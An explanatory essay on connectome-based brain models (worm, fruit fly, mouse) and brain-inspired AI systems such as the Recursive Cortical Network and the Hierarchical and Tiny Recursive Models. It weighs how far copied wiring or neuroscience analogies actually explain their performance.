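*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Nearly all are hermaphrodites, each with the same 302 neurons. John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the hermaphrodite's wiring diagram in 1986, after more than a decade of work. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices under an electron microscope, and followed each fibre by hand from one photograph to the next. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current flow directly between cells.

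Forty years after the worm's wiring was mapped, nobody has a simulation that does most of what a real worm does, even though any computer of the 1990s could have simulated 302 simple units. This suggests that the wiring diagram alone is not enough to reproduce the worm's behavior.

OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, cell by cell. Its programmers built a soft body with muscles that moves through simulated water or gel, and a separate model of the worm's 302 neurons that runs at several levels of detail. The body crawls and swims quite realistically. But in the best-known demonstrations the programmers supplied the wave of muscle contractions, so we can learn little about the neurons from the movement.

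In 2014 Timothy Busbice, who worked on the project, connected a simulation of the wiring to a Lego robot, with a sonar sensor in place of the worm's nose and wheels in place of its muscles. The robot backed away from walls, much as a worm does when something touches its nose. Busbice had not programmed this behavior, but it is one of the easiest for a robot, and he had to decide how the sensor excited the neurons and how the neurons drove the wheels.

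Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in Beijing got further in 2024. They modelled 136 of the neurons in fine electrical detail, and their simulated worm swims towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do. The map didn't contain enough information about the neurons' activity, so they adjusted the strengths of the connections until the neurons rose and fell in activity together roughly as they do in recordings from live worms. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a review of work on the worm, likewise concludes that the worm's physical wiring isn't enough to predict how its whole nervous system produces behaviour.

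### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome shows how many synapses there are between neurons, but it doesn't directly show how strong each synapse is, and often doesn't show its sign (whether it excites or inhibits the next cell). Knowing which chemical a neuron releases helps, but in the worm one such chemical, glutamate, excites some cells and inhibits others, depending on their receptors.

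The map also doesn't show how a cell responds to its inputs. Two neurons with the same shape and connections can react at different speeds or have different resting voltages because their membranes contain different channels. In most of the worm's neurons, voltage rises and falls smoothly rather than in pulses, so a modeller has to find the right response curve for each one.

Neurons also send some signals without synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides and chemicals called monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, which drift to cells the neuron doesn't touch. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* finds that the worm's monoamine network hardly overlaps with its wiring. In the monoamine network, a few neurons send signals to large numbers of others. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of the neuropeptide signals, based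 on which genes each cell uses and which receptors respond to which peptide. This network is dense, and several of its main hubs are neurons that biologists had hardly studied.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much this matters. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while watching the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals did not spread as models based on the anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that signalling outside the synapses was part of the reason. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, so if only one of the two maps were available, the signal map might be the better choice.

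The last omission matters most for general AI. A connectome is a snapshot and doesn't contain the rules by which connections change with experience. Even this worm can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that made it ill, but a simulation with fixed connections could at best behave like a worm that can no longer learn.

### Training what the fly's map doesn't show

Models of the fruit fly have done much better than models of the worm, even though the fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, nearly 500 times as many as the worm's whole body. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They took the wiring from electron microscopy and used backpropagation to find the numbers the wiring diagram lacks.

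Their model contains 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. The voltage v of each neuron follows this rule:

τ × (rate of change of v) = −v + Σ w f(v′) + resting voltage + light

Here τ sets how slowly the neuron responds, v′ is the voltage of a neuron that connects to it, and f is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, like the function in AlexNet's units. Only the light-sensing cells receive the last term. The strength of each connection is:

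w = sign × number of synapses × strength of one synapse

The synapse counts came from the map and the signs from data on which genes each type of cell uses. The strength of one synapse was unknown, so Lappalainen and his colleagues assumed it was the same for every pair of neurons of the same two types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are then twice as strong as five. There are 604 such pairs of types, each with one unknown strength. The values of τ and the resting voltage add 130 unknowns, for a total of 734. Without the map, the model would have had well over a million unknowns.

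To find these 734 numbers, the researchers trained the model to estimate motion in clips from an animated film. A small extra network converted the simulated neurons' activity into the estimate. It received activity from only one instant at a time, so the simulated neurons had to detect the motion. The researchers trained 50 versions from different starting points and used no recordings of neural activity.

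They then compared the ten versions that did the task best with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. Experiments had established whether 32 types of cell respond more to light getting brighter or darker, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also predicted that T4 and T5 are the cells that detect the direction of motion. In simulation, T4 cells did this mainly through inhibition whose timing depended on which way an edge moved, as experiments had found.

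Good predictions required both the detailed wiring and the training. With the complete wiring but random values for the unknowns, the models still predicted most preferences for light or dark, but they did poorly on direction. Models trained with only a list of which cell types connect to which also predicted poorly. Predicting whether a cell prefers a particular direction required the connections of individual cells, and predicting which direction it prefers also required the number of synapses.

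Even the full map and the right task didn't settle everything. The 50 versions disagreed about T4c, a cell that responds to upward motion in real flies:

| Response of T4c in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

A model with the correct wiring can therefore perform its task almost as well with one of its cells, T4c, working backwards. The backward versions had also swapped the light and dark preferences of two cells that feed into T4c. An experimenter could rule out all of these versions by recording from T4c alone, which would also correct the predictions for the two input cells.

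Lappalainen and his colleagues suspected that their method worked because neurons in the fly connect to few others, which leaves fewer ways to do the task. They tested this with artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They copied a network's wiring, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching units. When each unit connected to 10 per cent of the units it could have reached, the correlation was 0.85. At 80 per cent it fell to 0.38. Adding even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength kept the correlation above 0.9 throughout. Better measurements of strength could therefore make up for much that is still unknown, at least in a simple artificial network.

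This work relied on more prior knowledge than it appears to. The researchers already knew, from decades of work by others, that the circuit detects motion, and they chose the training task to match. For most of a mouse's cortex, nobody could say what the right task would be. The model also uses the same wiring at every point of the eye, as a convolutional network does. Anatomy gives good grounds for that assumption in a fly's eye, but not in a cat's cortex.

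### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues came closer to blind imitation. They simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's central brain without training the model on any task, and gave every neuron the same properties. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts, and fires and resets when it reaches −45 millivolts. When it fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and that voltage then leaks back towards rest. The researchers had to set only one number themselves, which was how much a single synapse changes the voltage.

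They started with feeding, because the taste neurons and the muscles that extend the fly's proboscis are both well known. When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the proboscis, fired in all 100 simulations. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one of 100, so the response depended on the fly's own pattern of connections.

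The model also made predictions that nobody had tested. In the simulation, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibited MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. Shiu and his colleagues then activated the same neurons with light in real flies. As the model predicted, the flies stopped extending the proboscis towards weak sugar water but not towards strong sugar water. In a second circuit, which makes flies clean their antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would not excite a cell, even though they connect to it directly through 78 synapses.

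The team could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent held. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is. In 106 of the tests, the team activated one type of neuron and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. Only 14 types had this effect, so guessing "no" every time would have been right in 92 of the 106 tests, or 87 per cent. The model was right in 101, or 95 per cent. Shiu and colleagues report that the overall figure falls to 84 per cent without these tests, which is still impressive for a model with one free number.

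The model's failures are informative too. No neuron in the model fires until something excites it, so inhibiting an inactive one has no effect. The model therefore got a cell called Phantom wrong. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory cell, which in a real fly probably allows a third cell to fire. Another cell, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but hardly at all in the model. The researchers guessed that it signals with neuropeptides. When they blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, feeding suffered just as it does when Usnea is silenced. They could find the fault because they already had a theory about what the model lacked.

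The two groups dealt with the gaps in the map in different ways:

| Missing from the map | Lappalainen and colleagues | Shiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a connection | Gene data for each cell type | Predicted from microscope images |
| Strength of one synapse | 604 trained values | One value for the whole brain |
| Cell dynamics | Two trained values for each type | The same published values for every cell |
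| Signals outside synapses | Left out | Left out |
| Learning rules | Left out | Left out |

Much of the fly's advantage over the worm probably comes from the choice of test. Both research groups working on the fly picked circuits whose inputs and outputs biologists knew well, and neither tried to reproduce the full range of a fly's everyday behavior. Fly brains are also very alike from one animal to the next, and their wiring provides much of what a mammal's cortex gets through learning.

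### Does the fly's wiring make a better machine?

Predicting a fly's neurons is useful to biologists, but an engineer would want to know whether the wiring also makes a network better at its job. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, including Lappalainen, tested this with Lappalainen's model in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026). They simulated objects flying towards the viewer and trained a small network to tell from the model's T4 and T5 cells whether each object would hit or miss.

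They compared the fly model with several others. One had the same cell types and voltage rule but lacked the map's details about individual cells, synapse counts and signs. It had about five times as many connections. As a stricter control, they pruned this network to the same number of connections as the fly model, then trained it further. They also tested ordinary convolutional networks and RAFT, a much larger network for estimating motion.

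The fly model needed 0.186 billion operations for each decision, while the largest version of RAFT needed 27,402 billion. The fly model performed well despite flicker, fog, jitter and noise. But the two controls without the detailed map were more robust in almost every test, and the fly model was the weakest of the three under every deliberate attack. The pruned network was also about as efficient as the fly model, so the efficiency seems to come from having few connections rather than from the fly's particular wiring.

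The comparison has weaknesses. The team trained only one copy of each network, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The pruned network had about 1.5 million adjustable numbers, against the fly model's 734, and it also had extra training. A fairer control would be pruned at random and share its weights as the fly model does. Still, this is the second network with copied wiring, after BioNIC, in which the wiring details brought little or no measurable gain in performance.

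The copy did reproduce one of the fly's mistakes. If the contrast of a moving pattern flips from one frame to the next, so that bright parts become dark, flies see it move the wrong way. People do too. The illusion is called reverse-phi, and a simple formula accounts for it. Take two neighbouring points, i and j, and let C be how much brighter or darker than average each one is:

motion from i to j = C_i(before) × C_j(now) − C_j(before) × C_i(now)

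If a bright spot moves from i to j, the first product is 1 × 1 and the second is 0, so the result is 1. If the spot turns dark on the way, the first product becomes 1 × (−1), and the result, −1, signals motion in the opposite direction. The fly model also failed to detect collisions when the object's contrast flipped. When the researchers searched for textures that would make the model fail, the ones they found reversed the same quantity. A biologist can use this flaw to design new illusions for flies, but an engineer who copied the wiring for a drone would have to remove it.

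### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced on X: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that he also claimed 91 per cent behavioural accuracy. That figure matches the share of Shiu's 164 predictions that held, but those predictions were about neurons and reflexes in real flies, not the virtual fly's behaviour.

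The company's own description is much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back. The virtual fly uses only a handful of the more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. These control its direction and speed, and the team chose by hand how strongly each of them affects, for example, turning speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies' movements, operate the legs. The team describes the visual signals as "somewhat 'decorative'", since they hardly influence what the fly does, and warns against taking the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough.

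So the brain model may well determine whether the fly walks, cleans itself or eats, but not how it walks. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. According to the same article, Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, but Eon's own account mentions only imitation. Philip Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, accepted that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

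Bingni Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made this point with a deliberately absurd model, connecting the worm's 302 neurons to the body of a fly (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, *The digital sphinx*, 2026). They randomly connected 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. A separate network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The model walked very much like a real fly, though worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

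All the learning took place in the added network, and the worm's wiring only gave it a varied enough signal. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done as well, though they don't report testing one. The journal's editors called the evidence for the main claim solid but wanted more extensive analysis. The work gives strong reason not to judge a copied brain by how lifelike its body looks. It doesn't count against Shiu's original model, which had no trained network and whose predictions the team checked in living flies.

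A better test would look inside the model. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, and a bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's model had such a bump, and how a model with no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, could control a body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to agree on definitions and criteria for success before anyone makes such claims.

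A newer map, of a male fly, does at least include the nerve cord. In September 2026 people were using that map to make virtual flies play video games and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code where he could find it. He found that in most cases a flexible trained program produced the behavior and the connectome was "beside the point". The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, could play only the one song it had trained on, and its maker said the fly hardly used what it saw.

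### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

MICrONS, the largest mapping project in mammals and the source of BioNIC's wiring, was meant from the start to advance AI. A research agency of the US intelligence services launched it in 2016, hoping that the cortex would yield better learning algorithms. The researchers showed films to a mouse and recorded about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then spent 12 days and nights cutting the same cubic millimetre of tissue into almost 28,000 slices, and photographed every slice.

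Because they had both activity and wiring from one animal, they could compare the two. They found that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect, even after accounting for the distance between them. This finding tells us something new about the cortex, but it concerns the results of learning, and the map doesn't show what rule produced them. No leading AI system uses an algorithm from the project.

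A human brain has more than a million times the volume of the MICrONS sample. At the same rate, one slicing machine would need about 40,000 years, though many machines can work in parallel. MICrONS produced around 1.6 petabytes of images, so a human brain would produce about 2 × 10²¹ bytes. Checking the results could be harder still. Software traces the fibres but makes mistakes, and Mineault estimates that correcting them in the first complete fly brain took 33 person-years. With the same effort for each neuron, a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 16,500 person-years and a human's 86 billion about 20 million. Mammals' neurons are also much larger than a fly's. The software is improving quickly, but it would have to improve by a factor of many thousands.

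Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the best-known attempt to set out the requirements in 2008, in a report called *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They divided the job into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. They estimated that a scan would need a resolution of about 5 nanometres within each slice, and slices no more than 50 nanometres thick. The computing power depends on how much detail matters:

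| What the simulation includes | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Neurons that fire pulses, and their connections | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity in each part of every neuron | 10²² |
| The main chemicals inside each part as well | 10²⁵ |
| Every molecule, moving at random | 10⁴³ |

At a workshop, most experts said one of the first three levels would be enough. The computing power those levels need differs by a factor of ten million, which shows how little anyone knew about which details matter. The largest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022.

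Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have already simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. They used about 14,000 graphics chips, and the simulation ran more than 60 times slower than real time. They had enough computing power for a model of that size but no map of the individual connections, so they took the wiring from brain scans, which show only thick bundles of fibres, and had the computer fill in the rest at random.

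The most recent assessment, by Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, gives recordings as much weight as wiring. It divides the problem into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and simulating them on suitable hardware. This division is sensible given the experience with the worm. Recording is a long way behind, even in small animals. It is harder still in people, because the most detailed methods involve changing an animal's genes or opening its skull.

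### Whether emulation could come before understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulating a brain would require a complete enough record of its parts, and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours from one moment to the next, but not an understanding of the brain as a whole.

Copying a system's wiring can reproduce its behavior even when nobody understands how it works, as a computer chip shows. Around 2010, enthusiasts used photographs of the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, to reconstruct its wiring. Their simulation could run old video games, and would have done so even if they had known nothing about how the games worked. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later applied the standard methods of their field to the simulated chip, such as destroying one transistor at a time to see which games stopped working. These methods revealed very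 little about how the chip processes information.

Steven Byrnes uses a similar example to argue the opposite. Someone with a program that factors large numbers by an unknown method can run it far more easily than they can work out how it works, but only because engineers know exactly what a processor does with each instruction. Nobody knows neurons that well. Their behaviour depends on a vast number of molecular details, some of which researchers wouldn't think to measure unless they already knew what the circuit was for. Nor could they simulate everything to be safe, since even a simulation of every transistor in a chip runs far slower than the chip itself. Byrnes thinks people would need to understand the algorithm to know which details to leave out.

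Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has worked on emulation for decades and wants it to succeed, takes much the same view. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) recommends emulation partly as a way to understand the brain. He starts from a forecast that spending on AI will grow enormously until about the early 2030s and then slow down. If larger networks haven't led to general AI by then, progress will depend on new ideas, and he expects some may have to come from the brain. He wants researchers to study how the brain's different methods work together, and to simulate circuits scanned from particular brains so that they can follow a single thought from start to finish.

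The strongest reply in favor of measurement is that there may be far fewer unknowns than neurons. Lappalainen's group reduced more than a million unknowns to 734 by treating all cells of a type alike. In 2023 the Allen Institute and others sorted the cells of the mouse brain into about 5,300 groups. Measuring how each group behaves would be an enormous but finite job, and biologists could do it in isolated cells without knowing what any circuit computes. They could then fit the remaining unknowns to recordings. The digit-reading experiment suggests that good estimates of connection strength would help a great deal.

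This has two difficulties. Cells of one type may differ much more in the cortex than in a fly, because they have learned different things. And fitting a model to recordings corrects only errors in the parameters the model already has. Shiu's model lacked neuropeptides, and adjusting its synapse strengths would not have added them, so someone had to suspect that they mattered.

A wiring diagram can also help people understand a circuit before they try to emulate it. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, expects scientists to know much more about the structure of nervous systems than about their function. He examined six types of cell in the fly's visual system and predicted from their connections that they respond to lines at particular angles. Hubel and Wiesel discovered such responses in cats by accident. If experiments confirm Seung's prediction,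 it will be a good example of using a map to explain a circuit without simulating it. His prediction also depended on 60 years of vision research, from which he knew what to look for.

Byrnes thinks the race between brain emulation and brain-like AI would be close only if researchers had complete maps of human brains before they understood how brains learn. Otherwise, he expects people to use their knowledge of the brain to build brain-like AI first, since they could replace any part they didn't understand with one of their own. An emulation has to get those parts right to reproduce a particular person. It also needs the brain's learning rule to form new memories or solve problems the original person had never encountered. Anyone who found that rule could put it in an ordinary program and train it from scratch, without a scanned brain.

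## Brain-inspired systems built for general reasoning

Nobody has found the brain's learning rule, so people who want to build a reasoning machine from neuroscience have had to borrow other ideas. One of the most ambitious attempts came from Vicarious, a San Francisco company founded in 2010 to build general AI. Its investors included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) explain in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* why the company didn't start with a worm or a wasp. They think evolution has fitted such an animal's circuits so closely to one way of life that working them out might teach an engineer a few clever tricks but little about intelligence. Like Mountcastle, they see the cortex as largely uniform, and they note that mammals gained many of their abilities by growing more of it. They therefore expected to find principles there that apply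 to many kinds of problem.

### The Recursive Cortical Network

The main system built by George and his colleagues, the Recursive Cortical Network, read CAPTCHAs, the strings of distorted letters that websites used to tell people from programs. The researchers chose this test because people can read a new style of CAPTCHA without practising on it.

A convolutional network turns a picture into a label. The Recursive Cortical Network instead models how a picture of letters is formed, with letters made of parts and parts made of short pieces of outline. Given a picture, it searches for the combination of letters that best accounts for all the outlines. If the letters "u" and "n" touch, the strokes in the middle may look like an "m", and a network that passes signals in only one direction may output "m". The Recursive Cortical Network compares "m" with "un" and chooses "un", because "un" also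 accounts for the strokes on either side.

The model took several features from the visual cortex, and its designers gave each one a purpose:

| In the cortex | What it could be useful for | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate columns for outlines and for patches of surface | An object keeps its shape when its colour or texture changes | Separate models of outline and surface |
| Sideways connections between columns that prefer similar angles | Outlines usually continue smoothly | Neighbouring pieces of outline have to line up |
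| Connections from later areas back to earlier ones | A small patch of a picture is often ambiguous | Guesses about whole letters change how the network reads each piece |

The sideways connections also fix a weakness in pooling. If every part of a letter can shift independently, the strokes can separate and the network may still recognise them as a letter. The connections make neighbouring parts shift together.

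In a 2017 paper in *Science*, the Vicarious team reported that the network had learned from a handful of clean examples of each letter. It then solved 66.6 per cent of puzzles from the widely used reCAPTCHA system and more than half of those in three other styles. A convolutional network trained on real CAPTCHAs was more accurate, but it needed about 50,000 times as many examples. Its accuracy fell to 7 per cent when the researchers moved the letters 25 per cent further apart, a change that would hardly trouble a person.

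### From letters to common sense

George and colleagues base their case for general intelligence on inductive bias, the assumptions a learner brings to a problem. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no learner can be efficient at every possible problem, because an assumption that helps with some problems hurts with others. People learn quickly across a wide range of tasks, so the brain must contain assumptions that are strong enough to speed up learning and broad enough to be useful almost everywhere. The researchers want to find those assumptions and build them into a machine.

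They judge a feature of the brain worth copying if it matches a regularity in the world and also makes an algorithm learn or reason more efficiently. This is a good test, because a feature that is only an accident of biology should fail it. The sideways connections pass because real outlines are mostly smooth and the connections help the network keep shapes together.

The case for extending this approach from vision to reasoning is weaker. George and his colleagues point out that speech and other natural signals also consist of smooth stretches with sudden breaks, so an assumption that works for pictures may work elsewhere. They also think common sense depends on mental pictures. Someone who hears that Sally hammered a nail into the floor can imagine the scene and tell that the nail was vertical. A vision model that can take scenes apart and put them together might provide this ability. But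 their network worked mainly on letters and simple objects, and it did not answer questions such as whether the nail was vertical.

The model built by George and his colleagues was more flexible than most vision systems of its time. After training, the same model could classify objects, separate them from the background, fill in hidden parts and draw new versions of a letter. The researchers accepted that specialised networks might do better at each task for a while, but expected unified models like theirs to do better in the long run because they learn from less data and handle unfamiliar pictures better.

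Vicarious turned to software for industrial robots, and Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it in 2022. George and some of the other researchers moved to DeepMind. A company can fail to reach general AI for many reasons, so the sale doesn't refute the idea of getting there by copying the brain. But the Recursive Cortical Network did not lead image recognition as AlexNet's successors did, and its best results remained in reading distorted text.

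### Puzzles meant to measure general intelligence

A more recent system was tested on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed with general intelligence in mind and published in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed loop with yellow and leave open shapes as they are.

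The grids can be as large as 30 × 30. The solver gets two attempts, and every square must be right. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers isn't enough. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, has more puzzles that require several rules at once or a rule that depends on context.

### A slow module and a fast one

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a network with only 27 million weights that seemed to do remarkably well on these puzzles. Most of its designers worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. They argued that an ordinary transformer can't carry out long calculations in one pass because it has a fixed number of layers. Language models get round this by writing out intermediate steps, which the team called "a crutch". They wanted a network that could reason at length without writing out the steps.

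Their design has two modules, both made of transformer layers. The fast module works on details and the slow one keeps track of the overall plan:

fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, puzzle), at every step

slow state ← S(slow state, fast state), once every T steps

With T = 2, the fast module runs twice, the slow module runs once, and the cycle repeats. A network that feeds its output back into itself often settles quickly, and further steps then change almost nothing. Here, each update of the slow state gives the fast module a new problem, so the calculation keeps going.

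The designers gave three reasons from neuroscience. Later areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than earlier areas do, brain rhythms run at different speeds (theta waves at 4 to 8 cycles a second, gamma waves at 30 to 100), and the cortex is full of loops. They added in a footnote that the two modules are abstractions and don't correspond to particular rhythms.

They also sent the error signal back through only the last step of each module, assuming that the states had more or less settled by then. They considered it biologically implausible to send the signal back through every step of the calculation.

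The whole calculation then repeats in an outer loop. The network produces an answer, training corrects the weights, and the network starts again from the state it had reached. The loop can run up to 16 times for each puzzle, and the network learns when to stop.

These are the percentages of puzzles solved. The plain transformer had the same number of weights and the same training data. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high setting, was a language model that reasons in words:

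| Test | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Plain transformer | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze | 74.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Sudoku and maze versions each learned from 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues also advertised nearly perfect results on Sudoku, but those came from a version trained on about 3.8 million puzzles.

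The comparison with o3-mini favours the smaller network, because Wang and his colleagues trained it on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on the answers. They also made 1,000 versions of each puzzle by rotating it, flipping it, shifting it or swapping its colours, and took a vote among the network's answers. o3-mini had no such training on the test puzzles.

### A comparison with the mouse cortex

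Wang and his colleagues then looked for a sign that their network had organised itself like a brain. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a system's activity varies in:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in four directions, the ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. If all the variation is in one direction, the ratio is 1.

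In the mouse cortex, later areas have a higher ratio than early sensory areas. In the trained network, the slow module had a ratio of about 90 and the fast module about 30. Both were close to 41 before training, so the difference came from learning. Wang and his colleagues said their network's threefold difference "closely matches" the roughly 2.25-fold difference in the mouse. They acknowledged that the evidence was correlational and did not show that the difference helped the network reason.

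### What ARC Prize found

The results attracted millions of views online. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI contests, tested the network on puzzles that aren't public, and it solved 32 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls 32 per cent impressive for such a small network. The network had scored about 41 per cent on public puzzles, so the drop was rather large, but a network that had only memorised the public set would probably have fallen to 10 per cent or less.

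ARC Prize then tested which parts of the design were responsible for the score. When its researchers replaced the fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same, the score came within about five points of the original. Some of that gap may exist because the two-module design does more computation with the same number of weights, and because nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. With a single pass through the outer loop, the two designs did equally well.

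The outer loop mattered much more. Letting the network refine its answer once added 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled the score. The benefit came mostly from refining during training. A network trained with 16 loops did over 15 points better than one trained without refinement, even when both had only one pass at each test puzzle. Training the network to refine its answers apparently made its first answer better.

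The researchers also tested how much training on some puzzles helped the network solve others. The original training set had 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the test. When trained on those 400 alone, the network still scored 31 per cent, so most of its performance came from studying the test puzzles' own example pairs. The altered copies also mattered, although 300 of each puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000.

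Another finding is more damaging to any claim of general reasoning, because it shows that the network doesn't receive the example pairs when it solves a puzzle. It receives only the new grid and an identification number, and must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training set until its weights are adjusted, whereas a person can start on a new ARC puzzle straight away.

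The outer loop can also be considered brain-inspired. Wang and his colleagues listed feedback loops among the principles they borrowed, and they compared the repeated corrections to brain rhythms that control when learning happens. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes the network's gains largely to recurrence rather than hierarchy. But an engineer could have thought of the loop without studying the brain. ARC Prize notes that it resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that also repeats its calculation and learns when to stop, and mathematicians have long solved equations by repeatedly improving a rough answer.

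Wang and his colleagues were therefore in a similar position to the Montgolfier brothers, who thought smoke lifted their balloons. Wang's team gave a detailed, scientific explanation, but they had not published an ablation of the two modules, which could have tested it.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and removed the biological reasoning altogether. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, thought the comparisons with the brain made it "incredibly hard" to see why the earlier network had its particular design. Her Tiny Recursive Model has one network of two layers, which does both jobs:

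notes ← network(puzzle, answer, notes), six times

answer ← network(answer, notes), once

She observed that the "slow state" of the earlier model was its current answer. When she converted it back into a Sudoku grid, it showed a proposed solution. The "fast state" did not, and worked more like rough notes. A network needs the notes to keep track of how it reached its answer, and if the answer isn't kept separately, the notes have to hold that too. One network can update both because it receives the puzzle only when updating the notes, so the presence or absence of the puzzle indicates which one to update.

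This also suggests a simpler explanation for the match with the mouse cortex. Wang and his colleagues had measured the slow state over many Sudokus with different solutions. If that state holds the current answer, its activity should vary in many directions, and in more directions as the number of puzzles grows. They found this pattern, though nobody has shown that holding the answer fully explains the match.

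With about 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 44.6 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, 7.8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 and 85.3 per cent of the mazes. A version with 5 million weights solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles. The model beat the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on all four tests with at most about a quarter as many weights. Larger language models have since scored far higher than both on the ARC puzzles.

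Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations on Sudoku show what happened when she put some of the older features back:

| Version | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4 |
| With separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4 |
| With four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| With the notes split into several states | 77.6 |
| With the error signal sent through only the last steps | 56.5 |
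| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0 |

The last change replaced the shortened error signal, which Wang and his colleagues had recommended partly because a brain could plausibly use it. The shortened signal depends on the states having settled, and Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they had not. Sending the signal back through a full round of notes and answer added 31 points, though this method is less like anything known in the brain.

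These ablations used one kind of puzzle and 1,000 training examples, so the numbers may not carry over to other tasks. The Sudoku version, which had no attention, solved none of the mazes. The network is still not fully understood, even with the biology removed. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that repeating a small network works better than using a large one because it is less likely to memorise scarce examples, but she says she has no theory to support this.

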